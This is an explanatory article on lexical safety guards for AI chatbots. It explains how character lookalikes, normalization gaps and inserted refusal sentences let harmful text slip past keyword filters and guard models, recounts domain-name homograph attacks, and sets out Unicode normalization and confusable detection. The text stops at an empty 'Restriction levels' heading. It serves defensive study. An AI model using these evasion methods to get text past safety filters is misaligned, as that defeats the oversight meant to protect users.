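# Text normalization and multilingual evasion of lexical AI safety guards

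## How lexical guards work and what it takes to evade one

A lexical guard is a filter on the input or output of an AI language model that classifies text mainly by its characters, words or familiar phrasing. Developers add these filters to chatbots and other products to stop harmful requests before they reach the model, or harmful answers before they reach the user. The filters are fast and need little computing power, and it is usually easy to see why one blocked a message. Their weakness is that people can write the same thing in many ways. A writer can misspell a word, swap a letter for a lookalike from another alphabet, encode the text, translate it or paraphrase it. A harmful text evades a guard when it passes because someone rewrote it and kept its meaning.

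A text that passes a guard can cause harm only if it then reaches a model that can read it and will act on it. That depends on parts of the system separate from the guard's word list.

### The path of a message

The user's text goes first to an input guard, which blocks it or lets it through. If the text gets through, the main model answers or refuses. A refusal comes from the model's own training and can happen with no guard installed. If the model answers, an output guard reads the answer before the user sees it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and comparative test of guards, also describes guards that sit inside the main model and monitor its internal activity while it computes. These usually need access to the model's workings, which a customer who rents a model over the internet does not have.

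Many products have only some of these parts. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, describe a system for school-age learners, now in production, that has input guards, a main model and an output guard. The system first checks a student's question against the most severe entries in a list of about 20,000 keywords and blocks it if any match. A small classifier then gives each sentence a probability of being harmful. The system uses the highest probability for the whole question, so that harmless sentences don't mask a harmful one. It blocks the question if that score is above 0.92 and sends it straight to the main model if the score is 0.04 or below. Questions in between also go to the model, but with added instructions on how to answer a young person safely. The system applies the milder keywords only after the classifier has assessed the context. While the model writes, another classifier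 checks the answer in stretches of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cuts it off if a stretch looks harmful.

Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their question screening may work poorly on new harmful expressions, multilingual input and deliberate disguise, which are the main ways to evade a lexical guard.

### Three kinds of guard

The simplest lexical guard is a list of words or patterns. A pattern, or regular expression, is a formula that matches a family of strings, such as every form of a verb. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard of this kind built at Intel. Its patterns match attempts to make the model ignore its rules, ten categories of harm and signs of harmful intent, and the matches add up to a risk score from 0 to 4. Some patterns lower the score. Programmers say "kill a process" when they stop a program, so that phrase counts as a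 sign of innocence unless the message also shows signs of an attack. On a mix of public benchmarks, the patterns flagged 38.7% of the attack items and 5.3% of the benign ones, and 16 of the 34 patterns never matched anything.

A list need not be guesswork. Fei and colleagues rank each candidate word *w* by how strongly it leans towards unsafe examples:

S(w) = [(N_unsafe(w) + α) / (N_unsafe(¬w) + α)] ÷ [(N_safe(w) + α) / (N_safe(¬w) + α)]

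Here N_unsafe(w) is the number of unsafe examples that contain the word, and N_unsafe(¬w) is the number that do not. The two safe counts are defined the same way, and α, typically 1, prevents division by zero. With α = 1, a hypothetical word that appears in 30 of 1,000 unsafe examples and 10 of 1,000 safe ones scores (31/971) ÷ (11/991), or about 2.9. The word is more common in unsafe examples, but a quarter of the examples that contain it are safe, and the score can't be used to tell which.

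A small classifier replaces the list with a neural network trained on labelled examples. It processes the whole sentence, so the effect of a word can depend on the words around it. One that Wang and colleagues tested has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by the standards of language models. The older moderation services from OpenAI and Google are also classifiers. According to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), their fixed labels make it hard to add a new category of harm, and they were not designed for long chatbot conversations.

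The heaviest kind of guard is a language model trained to classify messages instead of chat. It takes a prompt, optionally the answer, and a list of hazards, and returns either "safe" or "unsafe" with the hazard concerned. Strictly, "guard model" covers a classifier or language model of any size trained to label prompts or answers this way, but most people use it to mean these larger models. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts current ones at 1 to 9 billion parameters. They can take seconds per message without a graphics processor, which is one reason developers still use lists and small classifiers.

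Some trained guards react to individual words, as a word list does, so the line between lexical and semantic guards is not clean. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that two well-regarded small classifiers had learned to treat the single word "ignore" as evidence of an attack, because the word is common in attempts to override a model's instructions. Both flagged a harmless sentence that contained it. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested for the same problem by adding attack-associated words to safe prompts and measuring how many more of the prompts were rejected by guards and specially defended models. Some were strongly sensitive to the added words.

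Surface wording can mislead large guard models too. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted a stock refusal sentence into harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. For one guard model, at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of the answers, compared with 0.7% for neutral sentences. The likely cause is the training data. Of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts in this guard's training set, 10,651 were refusals, all labeled "unharmful". A guard can do well on such data by treating refusal phrasing as proof of safety. Two guards trained on more varied safe answers changed their verdicts on only about 5%, hardly more than with neutral sentences. A fragment of the refusal sentence that didn't refuse anything changed no verdicts, and the effect grew as the sentence became a more complete refusal. The guard was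 therefore responding to a familiar kind of phrase, rather than to single words or to the content of the whole answer.

Larger guards do somewhat better. In the three model families where Feng and colleagues could compare sizes, the smaller version was more exposed by 6 to 7.5 percentage points on average. But *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a small classifier that beat guard models of 8 billion parameters on XSTest, a benchmark built around innocent prompts that contain alarming words. A guard's design also matters. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tracked guards' scores as a text unfolded and found that guards that read left to right and then emit a verdict often jumped to "unsafe" when one alarming fragment appeared. Scores changed more smoothly in a guard that rated how well the whole text fitted a model of safe or of unsafe writing. Guards vary in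 their lexical dependence, so it is best to measure a guard's dependence before assuming that any particular rewriting will get through.

### One word, seen four ways

Rewriting a message can get it past a lexical guard because programs process text differently from how people read it. For example, suppose a toy guard blocks any message containing the word "cocoa".

A computer stores a word as a sequence of numbers. Unicode, the standard for representing the world's writing systems, gives each character a number called a code point, from 0 to 10FFFF in base sixteen (a little over 1.1 million values). The word "cocoa" in lowercase is U+0063, U+006F, U+0063, U+006F, U+0061, where the last code point is the Latin small letter a.

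A reader sees a glyph on the screen, the shape that a font draws for a character. Different code points can have glyphs that look alike. In many fonts, the Cyrillic small letter а (U+0430) is indistinguishable from the Latin a (U+0061). The Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* calls such characters confusable. If someone types "cocoа" with the Cyrillic letter at the end, a human still reads cocoa. The toy guard compares code points, so it finds no match and lets the message pass.

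The two letters belong to different scripts. The glossary defines a script as a collection of letters and other signs that one or more writing systems use. Scripts don't correspond one-to-one with languages. Russian and Ukrainian each use part of the Cyrillic script, and Japanese uses several scripts at once. So a sentence that mixes scripts can be ordinary Japanese, although an English word that mixes them is odd.

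A language model works with yet another unit, the token. A program called a tokenizer splits text into words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary and passes their numbers to the model. A common English word such as "cocoa" is likely to become one or two tokens. With the Cyrillic letter in it, the word will probably break into smaller and rarer pieces. Whether the model still recognizes "cocoa" in those pieces depends on its training, and the same is true of a guard model, which also reads tokens. Normalization, which rewrites equivalent spellings into one standard form, can undo some of these differences before a guard checks the text.

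### Two ways for a guard to be wrong

A guard that labels texts safe or unsafe has two error rates. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of unsafe texts that it labels safe. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of safe texts that it labels unsafe. The rules of Khan and colleagues missed 61.3% of undisguised unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 5.3% of safe texts.

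Because most traffic is innocent, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than detected attacks. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 messages are attacks. Those rules would flag about 39 of the attacks and about 525 of the 9,900 innocent messages, so only about 7% of the flagged messages would be attacks.

If a guard returns a probability, its owner can trade missed unsafe prompts for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold. Adding words to a word list or removing them makes the same trade less precisely. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a trained guard that relies too much on keywords will catch many unsafe prompts but will also turn away users who only mentioned something close to a sensitive subject. A low miss rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, because a guard could miss nothing by blocking every prompt.

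### The evasion argument

The case for thinking that rewriting defeats lexical guards has four premises.

1. The guard decides from the surface form of the text.
2. The rewriting changes that form and keeps the meaning.
3. The main model recovers the meaning.
4. The main model then complies.

If all four conditions hold and no output guard blocks the model's answer, the user receives harmful content. Any one condition can fail while the other three hold.

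A word list almost certainly decides from surface form. When Khan and colleagues disguised the spelling of their attack items in simple ways, the share that their rules flagged fell from 38.7% to 0.4%. Trained guards are often vulnerable too. Simple rewriting could evade most of the 15 that *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested. But a guard that weighs context may reach the same verdict on the original and rewritten versions of a text. By contrast, a small classifier that Khan and colleagues tested was still judging by surface form, yet it flagged more of the attacks when they were disguised. It also flagged 29% to 53% of the disguised benign items. It seems to have treated unusual text as a warning sign, which means it would also flag ordinary users' harmless text.

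To evade a lexical guard, a rewriting must change the text enough to avoid a match but not so much that it changes the request. If the toy guard blocks "cocoa" and someone writes "a hot drink", the request has changed, because a recipe for tea would satisfy it. If someone writes "Cocoa", the meaning is intact, but any guard that ignores case will catch it. List-makers also anticipate some rewritings, and the 20,000 keywords of Fei and colleagues include known disguised variants. When the list is short, a very large number of rewritings still avoid it and keep the meaning.

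Even if a disguised question gets past the guard, the main model may be unable to work out its meaning because the text is too garbled or is in a language or code the model handles badly. The user then gets a confused answer that is of no use. This happens less often as models improve, so old results on what models cannot read may no longer hold.

For a well-trained model, the argument most often fails at the premise that the model will comply. Khan and colleagues ran six models with no guard on 225 attack items, and the share of unsafe replies ranged from 4.0% to 12.9%. The models themselves refused most of the requests or failed to carry them out. This premise is in tension with the previous one, because a model that works out what a disguised text means has also worked out what it is supposed to refuse. For the attack to succeed, the model must understand the request well enough to carry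 it out, yet not respond as it would to the plain version. That can happen if refusal training covered mostly plain English while the model's general ability extends much further, but the guard's failure is not evidence that it does.

### From premises to probabilities

Because the premises come in sequence, a chain of conditional probabilities can express the argument. For a text whose rewriting has kept its harmful meaning:

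P(harmful answer) = P(guard misses) × P(model recovers the meaning, given a miss) × P(model complies, given a miss and recovery)

An output guard multiplies the attack's chance of success by the chance that the guard misses the harmful answer. If the rewriting sometimes loses the meaning, the chance that the meaning survives becomes the first factor. Wang and colleagues state the same condition logically, saying that an attack on a guarded system succeeds only if the guard allows the exchange and the model still produces something harmful. They therefore report both the share of attacks that pass the guard and the share that end in a harmful answer.

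Here is an illustrative case, with figures chosen for the arithmetic and not taken from any product. A guard misses 32% of rewritten harmful texts, the model recovers the meaning of 90% of those, and it complies with 5% of what it has understood. The product is 0.32 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0144, or about 1.4%. Changing one factor at a time shows how much depends on the other two:

| Illustrative case | Guard misses | Model recovers | Model complies | Harmful answers |
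|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.4% |
| No guard at all | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.5% |
| Text that the model can hardly read | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Model that refuses only half the time | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 14.4% |

Removing the guard roughly triples harm, while keeping it but putting a more compliant model behind it increases harm tenfold. A guard's miss rate gives only an upper limit on the share of texts that do harm through it, because a text must first get past the guard. The actual share may be anywhere below that limit.

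Real measurements show the same gap between getting past a guard and getting a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues tested 315 harmful Bengali prompts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, with different guards. With no guard, 14 of the prompts (4.4%) drew a harmful answer. Three input guards let through 95% to 100% of the prompts, and the harmful share stayed the same. A fourth stopped a fifth of the prompts without lowering that share. The strictest input guard stopped about two thirds and reduced the harmful answers from 14 to 9. Against an automated attacker that adapts over several turns of conversation, the three permissive guards let everything through, and the harmful share was 91% to 96%, about twenty times as high as in the Bengali test despite a similar miss rate. It is unclear which premise failed in the Bengali test, since a small model of that age may have refused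 the prompts or may have read Bengali poorly. The difference matters because a better model would understand the prompts, leaving only refusal as protection.

The word "given" in the formula means that the recovery rate must be measured on the texts that the guard misses. Multiplying an average miss rate from one study by an average recovery rate from another can therefore give a badly wrong result. In a hypothetical set of rewritten texts, half are lightly altered, and the guard misses 10% of these while the model recovers the meaning of all of them. The other half are heavily altered, and the guard misses 90% while the model recovers the meaning of 20%. The average miss rate is 50% and the average recovery rate is 60%, which multiply to 30%. The true share of texts that get past the guard and make sense to the model is 14%, because most of the texts that the guard misses are heavily altered,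 and the model recovers the meaning of few of those.

Evading a guard can also make the main model more likely to comply. When the guard's rules found nothing, the safety wrapper that Khan and colleagues built around their models sent the main model a message saying that no sign of harm had been found and that it should complete the task. On attacks with disguised spelling, the share of harmful tool-using tasks completed rose from 0% without the wrapper to 16% with it for one model, and from 12% to 28% for another. Each increase was only four tasks out of 25, but the mechanism is plausible, and rewording the message brought the rates down to 0% and 8%.

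All these rates are per text, and a person who wants a harmful answer can try again. At 1.4% per attempt, at least one of fifty independent attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request in one disguise may well refuse it in the next, so this figure is only a rough guide to how often repeated attempts would succeed.

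## Lookalike letters in domain names

The letter swap that gets "cocoa" past the toy guard first became a serious security problem in web addresses. In a homograph attack, someone registers a domain name that looks like a well-known one but uses different code points, so visitors who check the address think they are on the real site. Browser makers and the organizations that run domain names have been developing defenses for over twenty years. These defenses work fairly well, but they depend on conditions that a chatbot's guard mostly lacks.

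### How domain names came to hold other scripts

Domain names originally allowed only the letters A to Z, digits and a few other characters from ASCII, an early character code built around English. People who used other scripts had to write addresses in a foreign alphabet. *The Homograph Attack*, a short 2002 paper by Gabrilovich and Gontmakher, gives the example of a Russian news site, gazeta.ru, whose owners might prefer the address газета.ру. The paper also cites a forecast that English speakers would fall from 62% of internet users in 1998 to 37% by the end of 2002.

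The Domain Name System, which translates names into computer addresses, ran on ASCII, and changing it would have meant updating servers everywhere. *IDNA* (Faltstrom, 2003) describes a standard that changes only applications such as browsers. The browser converts each label (a part of the name between dots) to ASCII in two steps.

The first step, *Nameprep* (Hoffman and Blanchet, 2003), deletes some invisible characters, turns capitals into lowercase and applies NFKC, the Unicode normalization form that merges styled and compatibility variants of a character. It also rejects certain characters and checks text that runs from right to left. The second step, Punycode, keeps the ASCII letters and adds a short code that records the other characters and their positions in the label. The prefix "xn--" marks the result. The German word "Bücher" becomes "bücher" after Nameprep and "xn--bcher-kva"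 after Punycode.

Nameprep prevents many lookalike domain names. A computer can store ä as one code point or as an a followed by a separate umlaut. *Unicode Security Considerations* (Davis and Suignard, 2010) shows that both spellings of "ät.com" become xn--t-zfa.com, so nobody can register one to imitate the other. But Nameprep leaves a Cyrillic а unchanged, because its NFKC step merges only what Unicode defines as variants of the same character, and the Latin and Cyrillic letters are defined as different characters.

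Unicode has good reasons to encode lookalike letters separately. Older encodings did so, and text had to convert to Unicode and back without loss. The letters can also have different lowercase forms. Latin B and Cyrillic В look the same as capitals, but their lowercase forms are b and в. Resemblance also depends on the font. Davis and Suignard found that the digit 1 and the lowercase l looked almost identical in about 30% of the fonts on their computer. Hoffman and Blanchet concluded that nobody could merge lookalikes without a great deal of context, such as which fonts were in use, so Nameprep doesn't merge them.

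### The attack in 2002, 2005 and 2017

Gabrilovich and Gontmakher demonstrated the problem by registering a version of microsoft.com that contained the Russian letters с and о. Punycode did not exist yet, and most browsers needed an add-on to open the address, so their concern was with future attacks. In April 2000, a fake Bloomberg page had announced a takeover of a company called PairGain, and the share price jumped 31% before it collapsed. Many readers believed the page even though its address was a bare number. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher argued that an attacker with a perfect copy of a bank's address could pass customers through to the real bank for years while recording their passwords.

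By 2005 nearly every browser except Internet Explorer supported internationalized domain names. Eric Johanson then published a link that appeared to lead to paypal.com but had a Cyrillic а as its second letter. His post to the Full Disclosure security mailing list, *state of homograph attacks* (2005), gives the stored form as xn--pypal-4ve.com, which lacks the first Latin a. The trick worked in Firefox, Safari and Opera. Opera's makers replied that they had implemented the standard correctly and would change nothing. Their claim about the standard was reasonable, but the standard did not address lookalike letters, so users could still be tricked into entering a password on a fake site.

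Browsers later began treating domain labels that mix alphabets as suspicious. *Phishing with Unicode Domains* (Zheng, 2017) describes how Xudong Zheng got around this check by buying a lookalike of apple.com in which every letter before the dot was Cyrillic. Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed it as apple.com because they looked for mixed scripts and this label used only one. Fortune (2017) reported that Google rated the bug as medium severity, paid Zheng $2,000 and moved the fix up from Chrome 59 to Chrome 58.

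### What browsers and registries did

When a domain name fails a browser's checks, the browser usually still opens the site but shows the name in Punycode. Few people would mistake xn--80ak6aa92e.com, the stored form of Zheng's domain, for Apple's. Showing Punycode for every non-Latin name would be simple and safe, but it would make all Russian and Arabic addresses unreadable, so the debate has been over which names to show that way.

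Mozilla first relied on the registries, the organizations that run top-level domains such as .com and .org. According to CircleID's *Mozilla Implements TLD Whitelist for Firefox in Response to IDN Homographs*, Firefox displayed non-ASCII names properly under 21 whitelisted top-level domains and as Punycode everywhere else. Mozilla argued that script rules alone would miss the many lookalikes within the Latin alphabet, whereas a registry's staff could apply judgment. But many registries never applied to join the whitelist, and many new top-level domains were coming.

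In 2012 Mozilla therefore added a rule about scripts, set out in its *IDN Display Algorithm*. Firefox displays a label normally if all its characters come from one script or from an approved combination, such as Latin with the scripts of Japanese. Latin with Cyrillic or Greek is not approved. Chrome adopted much the same policy and later narrowed it to allow Latin to mix only with Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The major registries already refused other mixtures with Latin, so Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, expected the change to have little effect on legitimate names. But Davis and Suignard give XML-документы.com ("XML documents" in Russian) as a legitimate mixed name, and browsers following this rule would show it as Punycode.

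Chrome and Mozilla responded differently to Zheng's domain. Chrome began checking whether all the Cyrillic letters in a label belonged to a set of 22 that resemble Latin ones. If they did, and the top-level domain was in ASCII, Chrome showed Punycode. This affected about 2,800 (0.28%) of roughly a million non-ASCII .com names. Mozilla did not make a similar change. In the discussion in Mozilla's *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*, one developer argued that the rule treated Cyrillic as a second-class script because it happened to resemble Latin, and that owners might have bought such names in good faith. The same developer had never seen anyone lose anything of value to an all-Cyrillic lookalike. Other participants answered that registries had clearly failed to stop these lookalikes and do not control subdomains. Mozilla's bug report was still open in September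 2025.

The 0.28% figure suggests that Chrome's fix does little harm, but nobody in the discussion knew how many of the 2,800 names were legitimate or how many names the fix would affect under other top-level domains. Chrome's current rule partly addresses the second concern by exempting domains such as .ru and .ua, which host many Cyrillic names.

Registries can act earlier than browsers, before a deceptive name exists. IETF's *IDNA* (2024) points out that the current standard requires them to restrict the characters and labels they accept. Once someone registers a name, some registries also block its lookalikes or bundle them, so that they go to the same owner. Davis and Suignard consider registries better placed than browsers to find collisions, because a registry holds the list of existing names and can compare each new one against it. These measures work only where a registry applies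 them, and the .com registry accepted Zheng's domain.

### Where browser policy stands

Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* (March 2026 version) lists more than a dozen tests that each label must pass. Besides the two script tests, Chrome looks for mixed numbering systems, invisible characters and characters outside their normal use. The last test checks whether the name resembles a famous one. Chrome strips the accents, reduces every character to a standard lookalike (the "skeleton" of Unicode's confusable test) and compares the result with a list of top domains. It displays a match, such as googlé.com, in Punycode. Chrome can also block the page with a full-screen warning if the name resembles one of 500 top domains or a site the user has recently spent time on. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher suggested a similar check in 2002, in which browsers would use a map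 of identical letters to search for collisions.

The comparison covers cases that the script rules can't. In September 2017 the security researcher Ankit Anubhav found attackers spreading malware from a lookalike of adobe.com with a dot under the b. All its letters were Latin, so rules against mixed or foreign scripts could not detect it.

People keep finding gaps in browsers' defenses against lookalike domain names, often one character at a time. In February 2026, *Punycode encode U+0138 in the host of a displayed URL* (Christensen, 2026) added U+0138 to the characters that Safari's engine shows as Punycode. In October, researchers reported two other characters that get lookalike names past Chromium's checks, according to *Two Characters Can Bypass Chromium's Phishing Defenses, Researchers Find* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

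### Why this worked for names and what changes in a chat

It is hard to say how much fraud these defenses have prevented. Davis and Suignard thought in 2010 that people often overstated the danger, since most phishing used plain names like secure-wellsfargo.com. Attackers may have ignored lookalike letters because browsers caught them, or may simply not have needed them. But three features of domain names let the defenses make it much harder to imitate a famous name exactly, while burdening honest owners only slightly.

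A domain label can have at most 63 characters and is usually a word or two, so a second alphabet inside it is uncommon enough to be suspicious. Chat messages can be long, and people fill them with foreign names, quotations, mathematics and program code. A Russian programmer may switch scripts several times in a sentence. Checking one word at a time would also be unreliable. The Russian words for "and", "with", "at" and "about" can each be a single letter that looks Latin (а, с, у and о), and сахар, "sugar", consists entirely of lookalikes. Chrome's test for all-Cyrillic labels would flag all of these words in ordinary Russian prose. A ban on mixing scripts within a word would miss "cocoa" spelled entirely in Cyrillic letters.

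Domain names must also be unique. Because each has one owner, a new name can be checked against a list of existing names for lookalikes. Messages have no such list, since nobody owns a sentence and a message does not imitate a particular original. The simplest guards can still use part of this method by checking messages against a word list, as Chrome checks names against its list of top domains, and comparing words by appearance instead of by code point. A trained classifier has no word list, so it would need either training on disguised text or a cleaned-up copy of the message.

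Finally, a domain name has to get past a registrar, the company that sells it, and the registry behind it. Either can refuse the name before any user sees it, and every attempt costs the attacker money. A chat message needs no such approval. The guard is the first and perhaps the only check, it has to decide at once, and the sender can try another spelling a few seconds later. False alarms also do more harm. If Chrome misjudges an honest site, the visitor sees a hard-to-read address or, at worst, a warning they can click through, while an honest question that a guard blocks gets no answer.

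Hoffman and Blanchet wrote that Nameprep, a domain-name standard, was "explicitly not designed for processing arbitrary free text" and that programs should not use it that way. Davis and Suignard noted that people can still use a character in documents when it is excluded from identifiers, the special-purpose strings that name things. A chatbot's input is itself a document, so a developer who bans a character there takes it away from everyone who writes with it.

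### A deceived reader and a deceived machine

The domain attack deceives a person. The browser and the Domain Name System process the code points and correctly connect the user to the attacker's site. Zheng advises people always to use a password manager. According to Chromium, password managers automatically fill in a password only on exactly the right domain, so they won't enter a PayPal password on a site whose name contains a Cyrillic а.

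With a lexical guard, by contrast, the disguised "cocoa" gets past the program, but a human reader still recognizes the word. The guard misses it because of the same exact comparison that makes a password manager safe. Punycode makes the hidden difference visible to a person, whereas a guard needs to ignore the difference and treat the two spellings as one word. Converting the disguised word to Punycode would not help the guard, because "xn--" followed by a code is no closer to a word on its list.

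A fake domain has to look right to a human in the browser's font, so each letter has only a few good substitutes. In a chat, the sender already knows what the message says and there may be no other human reader, so a substitute only has to be close enough for the main model to work out the word. A table of near-perfect visual matches that works well for a browser may therefore be too small for a guard.

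## Unicode normalization and the detection of lookalike characters

Unicode offers two tools for recognizing a word despite unusual code points. Normalization converts the variant code point sequences for a character into one standard sequence, while confusable detection compares two strings by how they look. Registries and browsers use both to protect domain names, and a lexical guard can use them too, although the confusables data was designed for short names rather than prose.

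### Canonical and compatibility equivalence

The two spellings of ä that Nameprep merges are canonically equivalent, meaning that they represent the same character and should always look and behave the same. The Vietnamese letter ệ has five canonically equivalent spellings, because its dot and circumflex can both be separate characters after the e, in either order, or one or both can be built into the letter. A few symbols are also canonically equivalent to letters, such as the kelvin sign (U+212A), which is equivalent to the capital K.

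Compatibility equivalence is looser and links characters that are basically the same but differ in style or layout. The developer blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by paultendo, gives examples including the full-width Latin letters of East Asian typography, the joined letters ﬁ, superscript digits and mathematical bold letters. Readers can see these differences, which sometimes carry meaning. For example, 2⁵ is 32, but a program that replaces the superscript 5 with its compatibility equivalent, an ordinary 5, gets 25.

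### The four normalization forms

Each normalization form converts all equivalent spellings to one spelling. The forms differ in which kind of equivalence they use and in whether they separate accents from their letters or join them.

NFD (D for decomposition) splits every accented character into a letter and its accents, and puts the accents in a fixed order. All five spellings of ệ become e, dot below, circumflex. NFC (C for composition) does the same, then rejoins the pieces wherever Unicode has a combined character, so all five become the single code point U+1EC7. NFKD and NFKC (K for compatibility) work like NFD and NFC but also replace compatibility variants with their ordinary counterparts.

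The word "ﬁancé", typed with the joined ﬁ and a one-piece é, comes out differently in each form:

| Form | Characters in the result | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | ﬁ, a, n, c, e, acute accent | 6 |
| NFC | ﬁ, a, n, c, é | 5 |
| NFKD | f, i, a, n, c, e, acute accent | 7 |
| NFKC | f, i, a, n, c, é | 6 |

Suppose a guard's list contains "fiancé" in ordinary letters. If the guard converts both the list and the message to NFC or NFD, it will catch every way of typing the é but miss the ligature ﬁ. With NFKC or NFKD, it will catch the ligature too. The list and the message have to be in the same form, because an NFD message never matches an NFC list entry that contains an accent.

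The K forms can't be reversed. After NFKC, nothing in the text shows whether "25" used to be 2⁵. According to paultendo's *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, the makers of the programming language Rust chose NFC instead for variable names because mathematicians want to use π and its variant ϖ side by side, and NFKC would merge them. A guard can avoid the problem by normalizing its own copy of the message and passing the original to the main model.

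### What normalization leaves apart

Like NFKC in domain names, the other three forms keep letters from different scripts distinct. If someone types "cocoа" with the Cyrillic а, all four forms return it unchanged and the toy guard misses it again. The same happens when the Greek ο replaces the Latin o.

The Unicode normalization forms also keep invisible characters. NFKC, for example, does not remove a zero-width space, which marks a possible line break, so one placed inside a word prevents an exact match. It also keeps accents, so "cocoá" does not become "cocoa".

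paultendo's figures give an idea of how much of the lookalike problem NFKC solves. In Unicode 16, the Consortium's table of confusable characters had about 1,400 entries that matched a single character with a Latin letter or digit. NFKC turned 766 of these characters into ordinary letters and digits. It turned another 31 into a different letter or digit from the one in the table. The remaining 605, or 43%, came through unchanged. These figures count characters, not how often people use them, and probably flatter NFKC. The characters it resolves are largely typographic oddities, while those it leaves include Cyrillic letters that are on every Russian keyboard.

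### The skeleton algorithm

The Unicode Consortium covers lookalike characters in a separate specification, Unicode Technical Standard 39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, and a data file, confusables.txt. Version 18, dated August 2026, keeps the algorithm of version 17 (Davis and Suignard, 2025). The file maps each source character to a prototype, which is one or more characters that stand for everything of that shape. For example, the prototype of the Cyrillic с is the Latin c, and the prototype of œ is the two letters o and e. A character without an entry is its own prototype.

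The algorithm turns a string into a skeleton in four steps. An example input is "crèmе", written with a zero-width space after the r, è as a single code point and a Cyrillic е at the end.

1. Convert the string to NFD. The è splits into e and a grave accent.
2. Delete the characters that Unicode classes as default-ignorable, which normally have no visible shape. The zero-width space disappears.
3. Replace every character with its prototype. The Cyrillic е becomes a Latin e, and the m becomes the two letters "rn", because r and n side by side look like an m in many fonts.
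4. Convert to NFD again, since the replacements can bring in new accents or leave them out of order.

The result is "crèrne". The ordinary word "crème" has the same skeleton, so the two strings are confusable. Formally, X and Y are confusable if and only if skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y).

The skeleton is a code meant for comparing strings, not for reading. Applying the algorithm to a skeleton leaves it unchanged. A guard can compute the skeleton of every word on its list in advance, then compute the skeleton of each word in a message and look for an exact match. A simple list can then catch the disguised "cocoа".

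It also matches some ordinary words with each other. In lowercase, "modem" and "modern" both have the skeleton "rnodern", so a guard that blocked one would block the other, and the same happens with "com" and "corn". This is useful for domain names and usernames, where a reader may well mistake one word for the other, but in a sentence both are common words that nobody wrote to deceive. According to paultendo, the developers of Ergo, a chat server that uses skeletons to stop people from imitating each other's nicknames, removed the entry for "m" to reduce false alarms.

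Hebrew and Arabic text needs extra processing before step 1. Both scripts run from right to left, but numbers and Latin words inside them run from left to right, so the order in which a computer stores the characters can differ from the order on the screen. The full algorithm first rearranges the characters into display order, moves accents back behind their letters and swaps mirrored signs such as < and >. It can then match two strings that look the same but store their characters in different orders. Whether two strings look alike may also depend on the direction of the surrounding paragraph. The Unicode Consortium gives an example of two strings that look alike in a left-to-right paragraph and clearly different in a right-to-left one. When the direction is unknown, the standard method assumes left to right. A program can skip the rearrangement for text without right-to-left letters, because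 it makes no difference there. Some software, such as Lelis's confusables library for the language Ruby, doesn't support it at all.

### Detecting mixed scripts

A skeleton comparison needs two strings. Mixed-script detection needs only one, because it asks whether the characters in a string belong together.

Unicode records the scripts in which each character appears. Most letters appear in only one. Digits, punctuation and many symbols belong to a category called Common and fit with any script. Japanese, Korean and some other writing systems use several scripts, so the standard adds labels for these systems. A hiragana character gets the labels {Hiragana, Japanese} and a katakana character gets {Katakana, Japanese}.

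The resolved script set of a string is what all these sets have in common. If A(c) is the set of labels for the character c, then for a string of n characters

R = A(c₁) ∩ A(c₂) ∩ … ∩ A(cₙ)

If R is empty, the string is mixed-script. Otherwise it is single-script, meaning at least one writing system covers all of it. A word in hiragana and katakana has R = {Japanese}, so it counts as single-script. "Cocoа" with a Cyrillic а has an empty R because no label covers both Latin and Cyrillic letters.

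Version 18 of the standard changed one of these sets. Latin letters now also carry a label for Traditional Chinese mixed with Latin, which Chinese characters also carry. As a result, the Chinese word for karaoke, 卡拉OK, changed from mixed-script in version 17 to single-script in version 18. This removes a class of false alarms for Chinese speakers, but two guards that use different versions of Unicode can classify the same word differently.

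Because ordinary messages often switch scripts between words, the test works best on one word at a time.

### Three classes of confusable pairs

With resolved script sets, the standard can sort pairs of confusable strings into classes.

Two strings are single-script confusables if they look alike and their resolved script sets overlap. One example is the Croatian word "ljeto" (summer) typed with five ordinary letters and the same word typed with four code points, starting with the joined character ǉ. "Modem" and "modern" are also single-script confusables, since both are entirely Latin.

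Two strings are mixed-script confusables if they look alike and their resolved script sets have nothing in common. An example is "cocoa" in Latin letters and "cocoа" with one Cyrillic letter.

Whole-script confusables are mixed-script confusables in which each string is single-script, such as "Cocoa" in Latin and "сосоа" in Cyrillic. The terminology is awkward because "mixed-script" here describes the relation between the two strings, neither of which mixes scripts.

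The standard also defines a way to test a single string for whole-script confusables. The program considers every string with the same skeleton, discards those that share a script with the original and checks whether any single-script string is left. This test flags an all-Cyrillic "cocoa" without a word list, but it also flags the ordinary Latin "cocoa" because each has a lookalike in the other script. The Unicode Consortium warns that Latin and Cyrillic have so many lookalikes that the method is likely to flag a large number of legitimate strings.

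For domain names, the Consortium suggests looking at context. The Latin "circle" is appropriate in circle.com, and its Cyrillic lookalike could be fine under the Russian ending .рф, but browser developers may want to show a warning when either label appears under the other's ending. A guard could perhaps use the rest of the message in the same way and flag a Cyrillic word more readily in an English sentence. It would still have to allow for people who quote Russian words in English.

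### Restriction levels

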